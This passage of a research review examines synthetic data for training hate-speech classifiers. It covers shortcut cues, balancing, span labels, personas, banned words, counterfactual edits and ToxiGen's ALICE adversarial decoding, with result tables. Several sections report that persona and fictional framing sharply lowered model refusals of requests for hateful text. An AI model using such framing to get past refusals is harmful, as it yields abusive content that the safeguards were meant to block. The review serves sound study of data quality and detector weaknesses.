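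Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found a similar problem in yes-or-no questions about a passage. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 questions on given topics. Of these, 230 contained words like "only", "just" or "not", compared with 31 of 1,000 human questions, and such words often hinted that the answer was no. When the model rephrased its questions as web searches, the F1 of a classifier trained on them rose from 0.19 to 0.77. But 208 of the rephrased questions still contained such words, so the words can't have been the whole problem. Rephrasing slightly lowered F1 for questions generated from three or five examples.

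A classifier can use grammar as a cue even when the words are balanced. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, associate sequences of parts of speech with particular subject areas, sometimes so strongly that the association overrides the prompt's meaning. If a generator wrote threats as commands and counter-speech as complex sentences, a classifier could learn the sentence pattern instead of the meaning.

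One way to keep connecting words equal across classes is to change a post's class with the smallest possible edit, so that the hateful and harmless versions share almost everything else. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human and automated edits of this kind for training classifiers to detect harmful language. Human edits helped most, with ChatGPT's a close second. Automated edits did worse partly because they often changed too little to reverse the label, which would put wrong labels into the training data.

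### Losing real evidence

Balancing removes some evidence that a classifier should use. A threat aimed at a protected group makes a post hateful, and posts with threats are more likely to be hateful than posts without them. If every threat is equally common in all classes, a classifier can tell the class only from the context.

U-PLEAD has 3,737 dehumanising plans and 3,736 threatening ones, all with the same ingredients: a protected target, an unprotected target, a dehumanising comparison, a threat, two opinions and two supportive phrases. The class depends only on whether the comparison or the threat is aimed at the protected target. The policy requires this distinction, but it is hard to learn from a post that strings together eight loosely related phrases. This may be one reason classifiers' performance fell more than that of slot-filling models when synthetic posts replaced most of PLEAD.

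Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend correlations as useful defaults. When people are asked who the president of the United States is, they assume the question is about the present, although the answer would be different for 2019 or for a television series. Moderators make similar assumptions about short posts. "Burn them all" could be about old letters, but a moderator who knows nothing else has reason to look more closely. A classifier would have no such default if its training data were perfectly balanced, with phrases like this equally common in threats and harmless posts.

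They make an exception for social biases, where they want to discourage models from having any default. One of U-PLEAD's rules fits this exception, because making each insult equally common with every group removes stereotypes. Another rule makes each threat equally common in every class, which removes real evidence. Researchers could apply the first rule without the second, but nobody has compared the two.

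Ravuru and Srivastava found a related trade-off in toxic comment detection, where weakening the link between identity and toxicity reduced false alarms but increased missed abuse. One of their methods trains a small model on the shortcuts alone, so that the main model learns mostly what the shortcuts can't explain. They tried this with a set of shortcuts that mostly contain identity terms, and with the ten most predictive single words, all insults. With the first set, the main model was more accurate on harmless comments about each of eight identity groups, but less accurate on toxic comments about each group.

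Balancing worked better when they retrained only BERT's final layer, using equal numbers of comments with and without each shortcut in each class. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% on the combination of group and label where the model did worst, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for a platform that wants to treat groups equally.

### Can span labels restore the signal?

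Calabrese and colleagues address the loss of evidence with slot-filling models, which learn from labels on phrases, where "kill" is always labelled "threat". A fixed rule then determines the class from the slots, so a threat counts because it is part of the policy, regardless of how often threats and hate occur together in the data.

This largely answers the objection for slot-filling models, but it does not protect them from every shortcut. A phrase that always has the same span label is perfectly correlated with that label. By Schwartz and Stanovsky's reasoning, a model could learn to mark "kill" wherever it appears, including in "these shoes are killing me". To prevent this, the training data would need posts that use threatening words without making a threat, and U-PLEAD's plans do not specify any.

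Span labels also leave the connecting words unbalanced. The generator's recurring patterns could help a slot-filling model decide where a phrase starts and ends and which target it refers to. Human posts would lack these patterns, which could have contributed to the poor results on PLEAD after purely synthetic training, along with the different structure of the posts.

### Do the limits hold for current models?

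Recent experiments are more encouraging about balancing a single known shortcut. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, trained six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model judged solutions to maths problems, and the shortcut was an added opinion such as "I think this solution is correct". In the other, it distinguished attorneys from paralegals using their biographies, and the shortcut was gender. They made the shortcut correlate strongly with the label in training and reversed the correlation in the test.

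They measured how often a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 means always getting the order wrong:

| Training | Maths solutions | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed data | 0.06–0.08 | 0.27–0.38 |
| Balanced data | 0.69–0.79 | 0.94–0.95 |
| No training on the task | 0.11 | 0.76 |

Balancing worked here under much easier conditions than Serrano and colleagues faced. There was one shortcut, with two or three possible values and many examples of each. Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of overlapping words, and their test could detect even a small remaining bias. U-PLEAD lies in between, with about 200 groups of phrases to balance and new posts for each combination.

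In the bottom row, models with no training on the maths task mostly followed the stated opinion, so they already had the shortcut. This counts against one of Schwartz and Stanovsky's alternatives. They suggested giving up large training sets and relying on pretrained models with few or no examples, which would expose the models to fewer artefacts.

Matton and colleagues also removed shortcuts without retraining, by showing a model several versions of each test example and averaging its answers. For the biographies, Claude Opus rewrote each text with the other gender. A simple average scored 0.68 to 0.70 on maths and 0.91 to 0.95 on biographies, close to balanced training in most cases. An abuse classifier could likewise score several versions of a post, each naming a different protected group, and average the results. This would reduce its reliance on particular group names, but researchers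 must know the shortcut in advance, so the method would not help with connecting words they had not noticed.

Balance may even slow learning. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), Chou and Hoang trained very small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, with a shortcut based on whether the first number is odd or even. None of 30 two-layer models learned the true rule when the shortcut was right half the time, and so carried no information, but 23 of 30 did at some point in training when it was right 90% of the time. Using the largest number as the shortcut gave the same two results.

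Chou and Hoang suggest that a model first learns the shortcut, after which the examples that fit it produce almost no error, so the exceptions dominate training and push the model towards the true rule. In single-layer models, a strong skew did not help, and it made learning the true rule less likely when the shortcut was the largest number.

These models were trained from scratch, whereas Gemma and LLaMA had already learned what a threat is before they were given any posts from U-PLEAD. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against balancing abuse data, but it does show that a model can fail to learn the right rule even when the obvious shortcut is useless.

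## Do personas, banned words and other constraints give better data?

Researchers have also constrained generators by, for example, giving the model a character to play or a list of forbidden words. Such constraints may make the posts more varied, make single words less predictive of the label, or help a classifier trained on the posts detect more real abuse. In some of the results below, one of these gains came without another, although researchers often treat greater variety as evidence of the other two. The evidence is strongest for greater variety. Weaker links between words and labels came mostly from choosing which posts to request or keep, and few studies have tested whether a constraint improves detection.

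### How the constraints work

One early method was to show the model examples. To build *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short lists of sentences and had it add another sentence to each. Every list was about one of 13 minority groups and was either all toxic or all harmless. The researchers collected the first examples from hate forums, Reddit, blogs and news articles, then added GPT-3's best outputs. This produced 274,186 statements, with about as many from toxic as from harmless prompts for each group. The researchers wanted to stop group names from predicting toxicity and to cover hate without slurs or swear words, and 98.2% of the statements contain neither.

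They wrote 14,174 of these statements with an extra method called ALICE, in which a toxicity classifier influences each word as GPT-3 writes. ALICE scores each possible next word w as

score(w) = 0.5 · log P(w | text so far) + 0.5 · log C(text so far + w)

P is GPT-3's probability for the word. C is the classifier's probability for the wrong class, which is "harmless" when the prompt is toxic and "toxic" when the prompt is harmless. The search therefore favours fluent sentences that the classifier will probably get wrong.

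In *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024) assigned the content more explicitly. Each prompt specified a task (such as writing hate speech), a target and a type of abuse, such as irony or a threat. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 60,000 hateful statements covering about 300 targets and six types of abuse. It then took on the role of 19 personas, each with an age, religion, profession and political outlook, and wrote social media posts agreeing or disagreeing with 600 of the statements.

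Some of the personas in *PersonaHate* are based on real abuse. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read 305,616 hateful posts from the message board 4chan and describe the likely author of each. They removed near-duplicates and added 200,000 general personas from a public collection. They then selected the 2,285 personas used in the prompts from this pool by repeatedly picking the one least like those already chosen.

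Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, placed personas in real Reddit discussions. Each persona combines a user profile, including interests and usual comment length, with a separate strategy for causing trouble. The model reads a thread and adds a harmful comment in that role. In a thread about the usernames of Korean pop stars, a persona interested in 1990s pop culture mocked the stars' plastic surgery, and another interested in military history compared their names to those of North Korean hackers.

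Cegin, Pecher and colleagues (2024) tested banned words in two rounds in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance*. They first asked models for ordinary paraphrases. A simple word-counting classifier then identified the three words that best predicted each label, and the second prompt banned those words. They also tested "hints", which add three unusual earlier paraphrases to the prompt as examples. They used news articles, reviews and spoken commands rather than abuse, and older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

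Counterfactual pairs are the most direct way to counter a known cue. In Román Jaimes's sentence-pair experiment, GPT-5-mini edited the first sentence to change the label, and both GPT-5-mini and a Gemini model had to approve each edit.

The studies differ in what they compared the constrained output with:

| Constraint | Problem it targets | Comparison without the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of one group and class | Group names and slurs as cues | None |
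| Steering by a classifier | Posts that are too easy to classify | Yes, including trained classifiers |
| Task, target and type | Missing groups and kinds of abuse | None |
| Personas | Repetitive wording and viewpoints | For variety and refusals only |
| Personas in real threads | Repetitive comments | For variety and harmfulness |
| Banned words | Repetitive wording | Yes, including trained classifiers |
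| Counterfactual pairs | Phrases that predict a label | A model without the extra training |

### More varied text

Zhang and colleagues compared persona prompts with direct requests for negative statements about the same 34 groups, using GPT-4o-mini for both. They turned each text into a vector and measured the average distance between texts, which was 0.42 with direct requests and 0.58 with personas. Personas that differed more from each other tended to produce texts that differed more, with a correlation of 0.61.

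The size of the gain is uncertain because the persona prompts also presented the task as fiction. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of direct requests but only 29.5% of persona requests. The texts generated by direct requests may therefore have been an unusual minority that the model didn't block, or may have included refusals, which tend to sound alike. A fairer comparison would keep the fictional framing and remove only the persona.

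Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) ran a cleaner test of personas, though outside abuse detection. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, they gave two models 100 creative writing tasks, with and without personas. The detailed personas came from the same public collection that Zhang and colleagues used, and the short ones kept only the first clause, such as "a PR manager". Some prompts also set a length limit based on a human answer to the same task.

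The table shows two of their measures. The compression ratio is how much software can shrink the answers, and repetitive text shrinks more. The repetition score reflects how often long word sequences recur in different answers. Lower values on both measures mean more varied answers. The human answers had a compression ratio of 2.51 and a repetition score of 0.55.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3, compression | Llama 3.3, repetition | DeepSeek-V3, compression | DeepSeek-V3, repetition |
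|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 2.77 | 1.89 | 2.36 | 0.86 |
| Short persona | 2.71 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 0.54 |
| Detailed persona | 2.71 | 2.50 | 2.27 | 0.59 |
| No persona, length limit | 2.57 | 0.52 | 2.29 | 0.11 |
| Detailed persona, length limit | 2.51 | 0.68 | 2.20 | 0.09 |

Personas made the text slightly harder to compress, but they also increased Llama's repetition across answers and made DeepSeek's answers more uniform in length. Adding more detail to the personas made almost no difference. The length limit was far more effective at reducing repetition in both models, so for short posts it is worth trying before collecting hundreds of thousands of personas. Personas may matter more for abuse, where the speaker's beliefs shape the content, but nobody has run this comparison on abusive posts.

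In Reddit threads, personas increased the vocabulary of all three models that Lee and colleagues tested. Some of that increase comes from longer comments, because more text almost always contains more different words. GPT-4o's vocabulary grew from 4,707 to 6,902 words, but its type-token ratio (different words divided by total words) fell from 0.078 to 0.066. These figures imply that its total text grew from about 60,000 to 105,000 words. The results for Llama and DeepSeek are more convincing, because their ratios rose even though they also wrote more.

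The type-token ratio can also mislead by making a poor dataset look diverse. When Lee and colleagues asked for openly abusive comments instead of trolling, GPT-4o without personas had the highest ratio of any model, 0.367, but it mostly refused, so its whole vocabulary was only 152 words.

Banning certain words increased the number of different words in the generated data by about 2% to 10% in all 30 combinations of model and dataset that Cegin and colleagues tested, but they report that the increase was not statistically significant. Banning the most predictive words gave a larger vocabulary than banning random ones in 19 of the 30 combinations, and a smaller vocabulary in three.

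### Fewer links between words and labels

More varied posts can still contain strong cues to the label. If a hundred personas insult immigrants in a hundred different ways and none defends immigrants, the word "immigrants" still predicts hate perfectly.

In *PersonaHate*, the way texts were selected removed this link. Before selection, judges had labelled 27.0% of the texts about Jews as hateful, compared with 3.5% of those about atheists. Zhang and colleagues then selected up to 1,000 hateful texts per group and an equal number of harmless ones, so half of the selected texts about each group are hateful. However, the training set contains only 8.5% of the usable texts. The same selection would have worked on texts written without personas.

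After the groups were balanced, the share of hateful texts still differed between generators. About 18.7% of Llama's texts were hateful, compared with 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. If the researchers drew at random within each group and class, roughly 59% of the selected Llama texts and 19% of the selected GPT-4o-mini texts would be hateful. The generator's style is therefore a cue to the label, as in Shen and colleagues' data. Drawing equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each generator would remove this cue.

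A persona can become a cue in the same way. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's texts were hateful about three times as often with 4chan personas as with general ones (21.3% against 6.8%). Both figures are well above the 3.6% they give for all the model's texts, so the gap is more informative than the exact percentages. If the selected hateful texts mostly have 4chan speakers, a classifier could learn to recognise that way of speaking and miss hatred that is politely worded.

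Kumar and colleagues found signs that such traits are visible in the text. From five posts by one persona, GPT-4 Turbo could guess the persona's age group and whether it was an immigrant more than half the time. The model also made Baptist personas more hateful than Protestant or Taoist ones. A classifier trained on these posts might associate Baptist vocabulary with hate. But there were only 19 personas, so a difference between religions may come from one or two of them.

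Kumar and colleagues had each persona argue both sides, a sensible safeguard, so the same groups and speakers appear in both classes. After filtering, their dataset contained 8,671 posts that agreed with a hateful statement and 6,752 that disagreed. Other words can still reveal the class. One published post that disagrees opens with "@hater", a form of address that would rarely appear in a post expressing hate.

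*ToxiGen*'s labels are similarly balanced, so a group's name is a weak predictor of the assigned label. But the labels come from the prompts, and a large share of the toxic ones are wrong. In a sample of 8,960 statements, annotators found that only 58% of those from toxic prompts were toxic with ordinary generation, and 67% with ALICE. Length also remains a cue within some groups. Toxic statements about women average 81 characters and harmless ones 64, while toxic statements about Asian people average 77 and harmless ones 93.

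Cegin and colleagues' banned words are the best predictors of each label, so banning them could weaken the links between words and labels. However, the study measured only variety and classifier accuracy, not whether those links weakened. For abusive posts, the list would probably consist of common insults and some group names. A model that can't use its most frequent insult may use another, which then becomes the new cue. Researchers would therefore have to update the list after every round and count the words in both classes.

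Only the counterfactual pairs guarantee that a chosen phrase stops predicting the label, since each phrase appears once with the old label and once with a new one. Román Jaimes checked this with a model that saw only the second sentence, which is the same in both versions of a pair, so the model could not get both right. Its accuracy was 49.3%, so it got exactly one version right in 98.6% of pairs. It was probably still following the old cue, which now failed half the time.

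The edits also changed the balance of classes. GPT-5-mini never produced a neutral example, where the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, so the share of neutral examples in the paired data fell from a third to a sixth. An abuse dataset built this way would need a separate check that the edits had not made one class rarer.

### Better detection of real abuse

Cegin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that vocabulary size is a poor guide to which data will train the better classifier, at least on their tasks and with only a few hundred examples per dataset. Hints increased the number of different words in only 9 of 30 combinations, yet a Mistral classifier trained on the results had a higher average accuracy in 25, and the gain was significant in 14. Banned words increased variety in all 30 combinations but significantly improved the Mistral classifier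 in only nine and made it worse in two. With BERT, banned words significantly helped once and hurt three times.

Among the abuse studies discussed here, only *ToxiGen* trained classifiers on posts with and without a generation constraint. Hartvigsen and colleagues further trained two toxicity classifiers on equally large sets of ALICE and ordinary statements. The scores show how reliably each classifier ranks toxic texts above harmless ones, with 0.5 for guessing. The human-written column averages the three human datasets they tested:

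| Classifier and extra training | Human-written posts | *ToxiGen* test statements |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, none | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| HateBERT, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| HateBERT, ALICE | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| HateBERT, both | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| RoBERTa, none | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| RoBERTa, ALICE | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, both | 0.63 | 0.93 |

Training on synthetic statements improved results on human posts, but ALICE did not consistently help more than ordinary generation. Compared with ordinary generation, it gave RoBERTa a slightly higher average and HateBERT a slightly lower one. Combining ALICE and ordinary statements worked best, perhaps because they complement each other or because the combined set was twice as large.

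The much larger gains on *ToxiGen*'s own statements suggest that the classifiers also learned the style of the generation method. HateBERT trained on ALICE statements scored 1.00 on other ALICE statements and 0.80 on ordinary ones. When trained on ordinary statements instead, it scored 0.95 on ordinary ones and 0.80 on ALICE ones. GPT-3 generated both kinds, so a change in decoding method alone can leave a pattern that a classifier picks up.

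Familiarity with synthetic text also explains part of *PersonaHate*'s reported success. Zhang and colleagues average F1 over four benchmarks, but one of them is *HATEBENCH*, which consists of posts written by language models. Separating it from the three human benchmarks changes the picture for classifiers that already had hate speech training:

| Model given extra training on *PersonaHate* | F1 on human benchmarks, before → after | F1 on *HATEBENCH*, before → after |
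|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 69.6 → 71.6 | 75.4 → 86.8 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 69.1 → 69.8 | 78.1 → 87.1 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 73.8 → 73.8 | 79.4 → 87.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 77.1 → 76.3 | 82.7 → 87.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 → 75.9 | 78.3 → 85.8 |

The four specialised classifiers gained between 4 and 11 points on machine-written posts and at most 2 on human-written ones. Cardiff-RoBERTa, the best of them, got slightly worse on human posts. Llama, a general model with no special training for this task, improved about equally on both. *PersonaHate* therefore seems useful for teaching a model the task, but does little to improve results on human posts if the model has already learned from good human data.

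The dataset may be more valuable when a new kind of abuse appears. Zhang and colleagues used personas to generate only 540 labelled examples on six recent topics, including vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Training on them raised Llama's F1 on a separate benchmark from 61.0% to 76.7%. The researchers did not test synthetic posts without personas, which would be the practical alternative because human examples of a new topic are scarce at first.

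With 10,000 examples, a classifier trained on five groups and one generator had an average F1 of 72.4%. Using all 34 groups raised it to 74.7%, while using eight generators with the original five groups raised it to 76.4%. The reported gain of 10.2 points from covering more groups compares 2,000 examples with 10,000, so some of it probably comes from the extra data.

None of these comparisons removed the personas, so the effect of personas on detection is unknown. The same is true of U-PLEAD's ban on opening with the target. Researchers could test personas with a simple experiment that uses the same fictional prompt with and without a character to generate two training sets of equal size, with the same groups, classes and generators, and then tests a classifier trained on each set on human posts.

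Kumar et al. and Lee et al. used their posts only to test existing detectors. Kumar et al. tested three models on text written with and without personas. The models recognised 93% to 95% of the hateful statements written without personas and 91% to 92% of the posts in which a persona agreed with hate, so personas made hate only slightly harder to detect. They correctly classified only 30% to 32% of the posts in which the persona disagreed. The difficulty came mainly from counter-speech, which a prompt could request without any persona.

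Lee and colleagues' trolling comments were even harder to detect. Four detectors caught an average of 13.5% of them, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% for two sets of human trolling. But trolling is often allowed. One human comment in the prompts, an example of the "shocking" strategy, reads "We need a cartel vs ISIS/TALIBAN simulator game", and there is no reason for a hate speech detector to flag it. The test with openly abusive categories is more relevant. In that test, the detectors caught 31.1% of the synthetic comments and 63.2% of the comments in the human dataset that supplied the categories.

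These are useful warnings about the detectors, but posts that fool a detector are not necessarily good training data. A post may be hard to classify because it is subtle or because its label is wrong. Training on Lee and colleagues' comments would also require harmless comments from the same models. Otherwise, a detector could learn to treat machine writing as a sign of abuse.

### What the constraints cost

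Steering generation towards a classifier's mistakes can also produce posts with the wrong label. Hartvigsen and colleagues ran the same 62 toxic prompts with ordinary generation and with ALICE, which steers in this way. Annotators judged 42 of the ordinary statements toxic, but only 25 of the ALICE ones. In the larger sample of 8,960 statements, ALICE had the higher share of correct toxic labels, but the two methods did not use the same prompts, so the small test is fairer. It suggests that mislabelling is a serious problem with ALICE. Steering a statement to look harmless to the classifier can remove its toxicity, but the statement keeps its toxic label.

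ALICE did not obviously reduce fluency. Its statements had an average perplexity of 24 under GPT-2, against 105 for ordinary ones. Lower perplexity means that the model gave the words higher probabilities, so ALICE's statements were more predictable. This could mean smoother sentences, but also more formulaic ones.

Personas made harmful requests more likely to succeed. In Lee and colleagues' threads, they raised the share of comments that two language models classified as harmful from 90.4% to 96.8%, mostly because GPT-4o and DeepSeek complied more often. Only 13.9% of the texts in *PersonaHate* were hateful, partly because half of the prompts were for positive views. Even with personas, Claude 3 Haiku refused 87.7% of the requests in the refusal test, so the models that refuse most often still contribute little hateful text.

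Extra labelling can make up for a low yield, with some loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues used six automatic judges and required four votes for a hateful label. These labels matched the majority label from three human annotators in 87.0% of 400 sampled texts. When all three annotators agreed, the match was 98.2%, so most of the disagreement was about borderline cases.

Annotators also rated the persona texts less natural than real posts, at 4.06 out of 5 compared with 4.47, and took 59.0% of them for human writing, compared with 77.5% of the real posts. The test didn't include persona-free texts, so the personas may have made the writing more natural or less.

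Banning words did not damage the labels in Cegin and colleagues' study, where people checked half of the paraphrases and found none with the wrong meaning. Abuse is a harder case because an insult without its usual insulting word may become mild criticism, whereas a flight request keeps its meaning without the word "flight". Casula's paraphrases often lost their hateful meaning even though no words were banned.

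The main danger with counterfactual pairs is an edit that fails to change the class. Román Jaimes reduced that risk by using two automatic judges, but it is usually easier to tell whether one sentence contradicts another than whether a post is hateful. Current models may produce fewer failed edits than the models Sen and colleagues tested in 2023.

Combining constraints in one prompt does not reliably combine their benefits. Cegin and colleagues combined banned words, which had increased variety the most, with hints, which had helped classifiers the most. The combination raised the number of different words in only 18 of 30 cases. It never significantly improved BERT over plain prompting and made it significantly worse in five cases. The researchers suspect that the longer instructions were too complicated for the models, which fits Vasileva's finding that models satisfy all the constraints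 in a prompt less often as the number grows. The researchers suggest splitting the constraints into separate steps, which would also make it possible to check after each step whether the post still has the right label.
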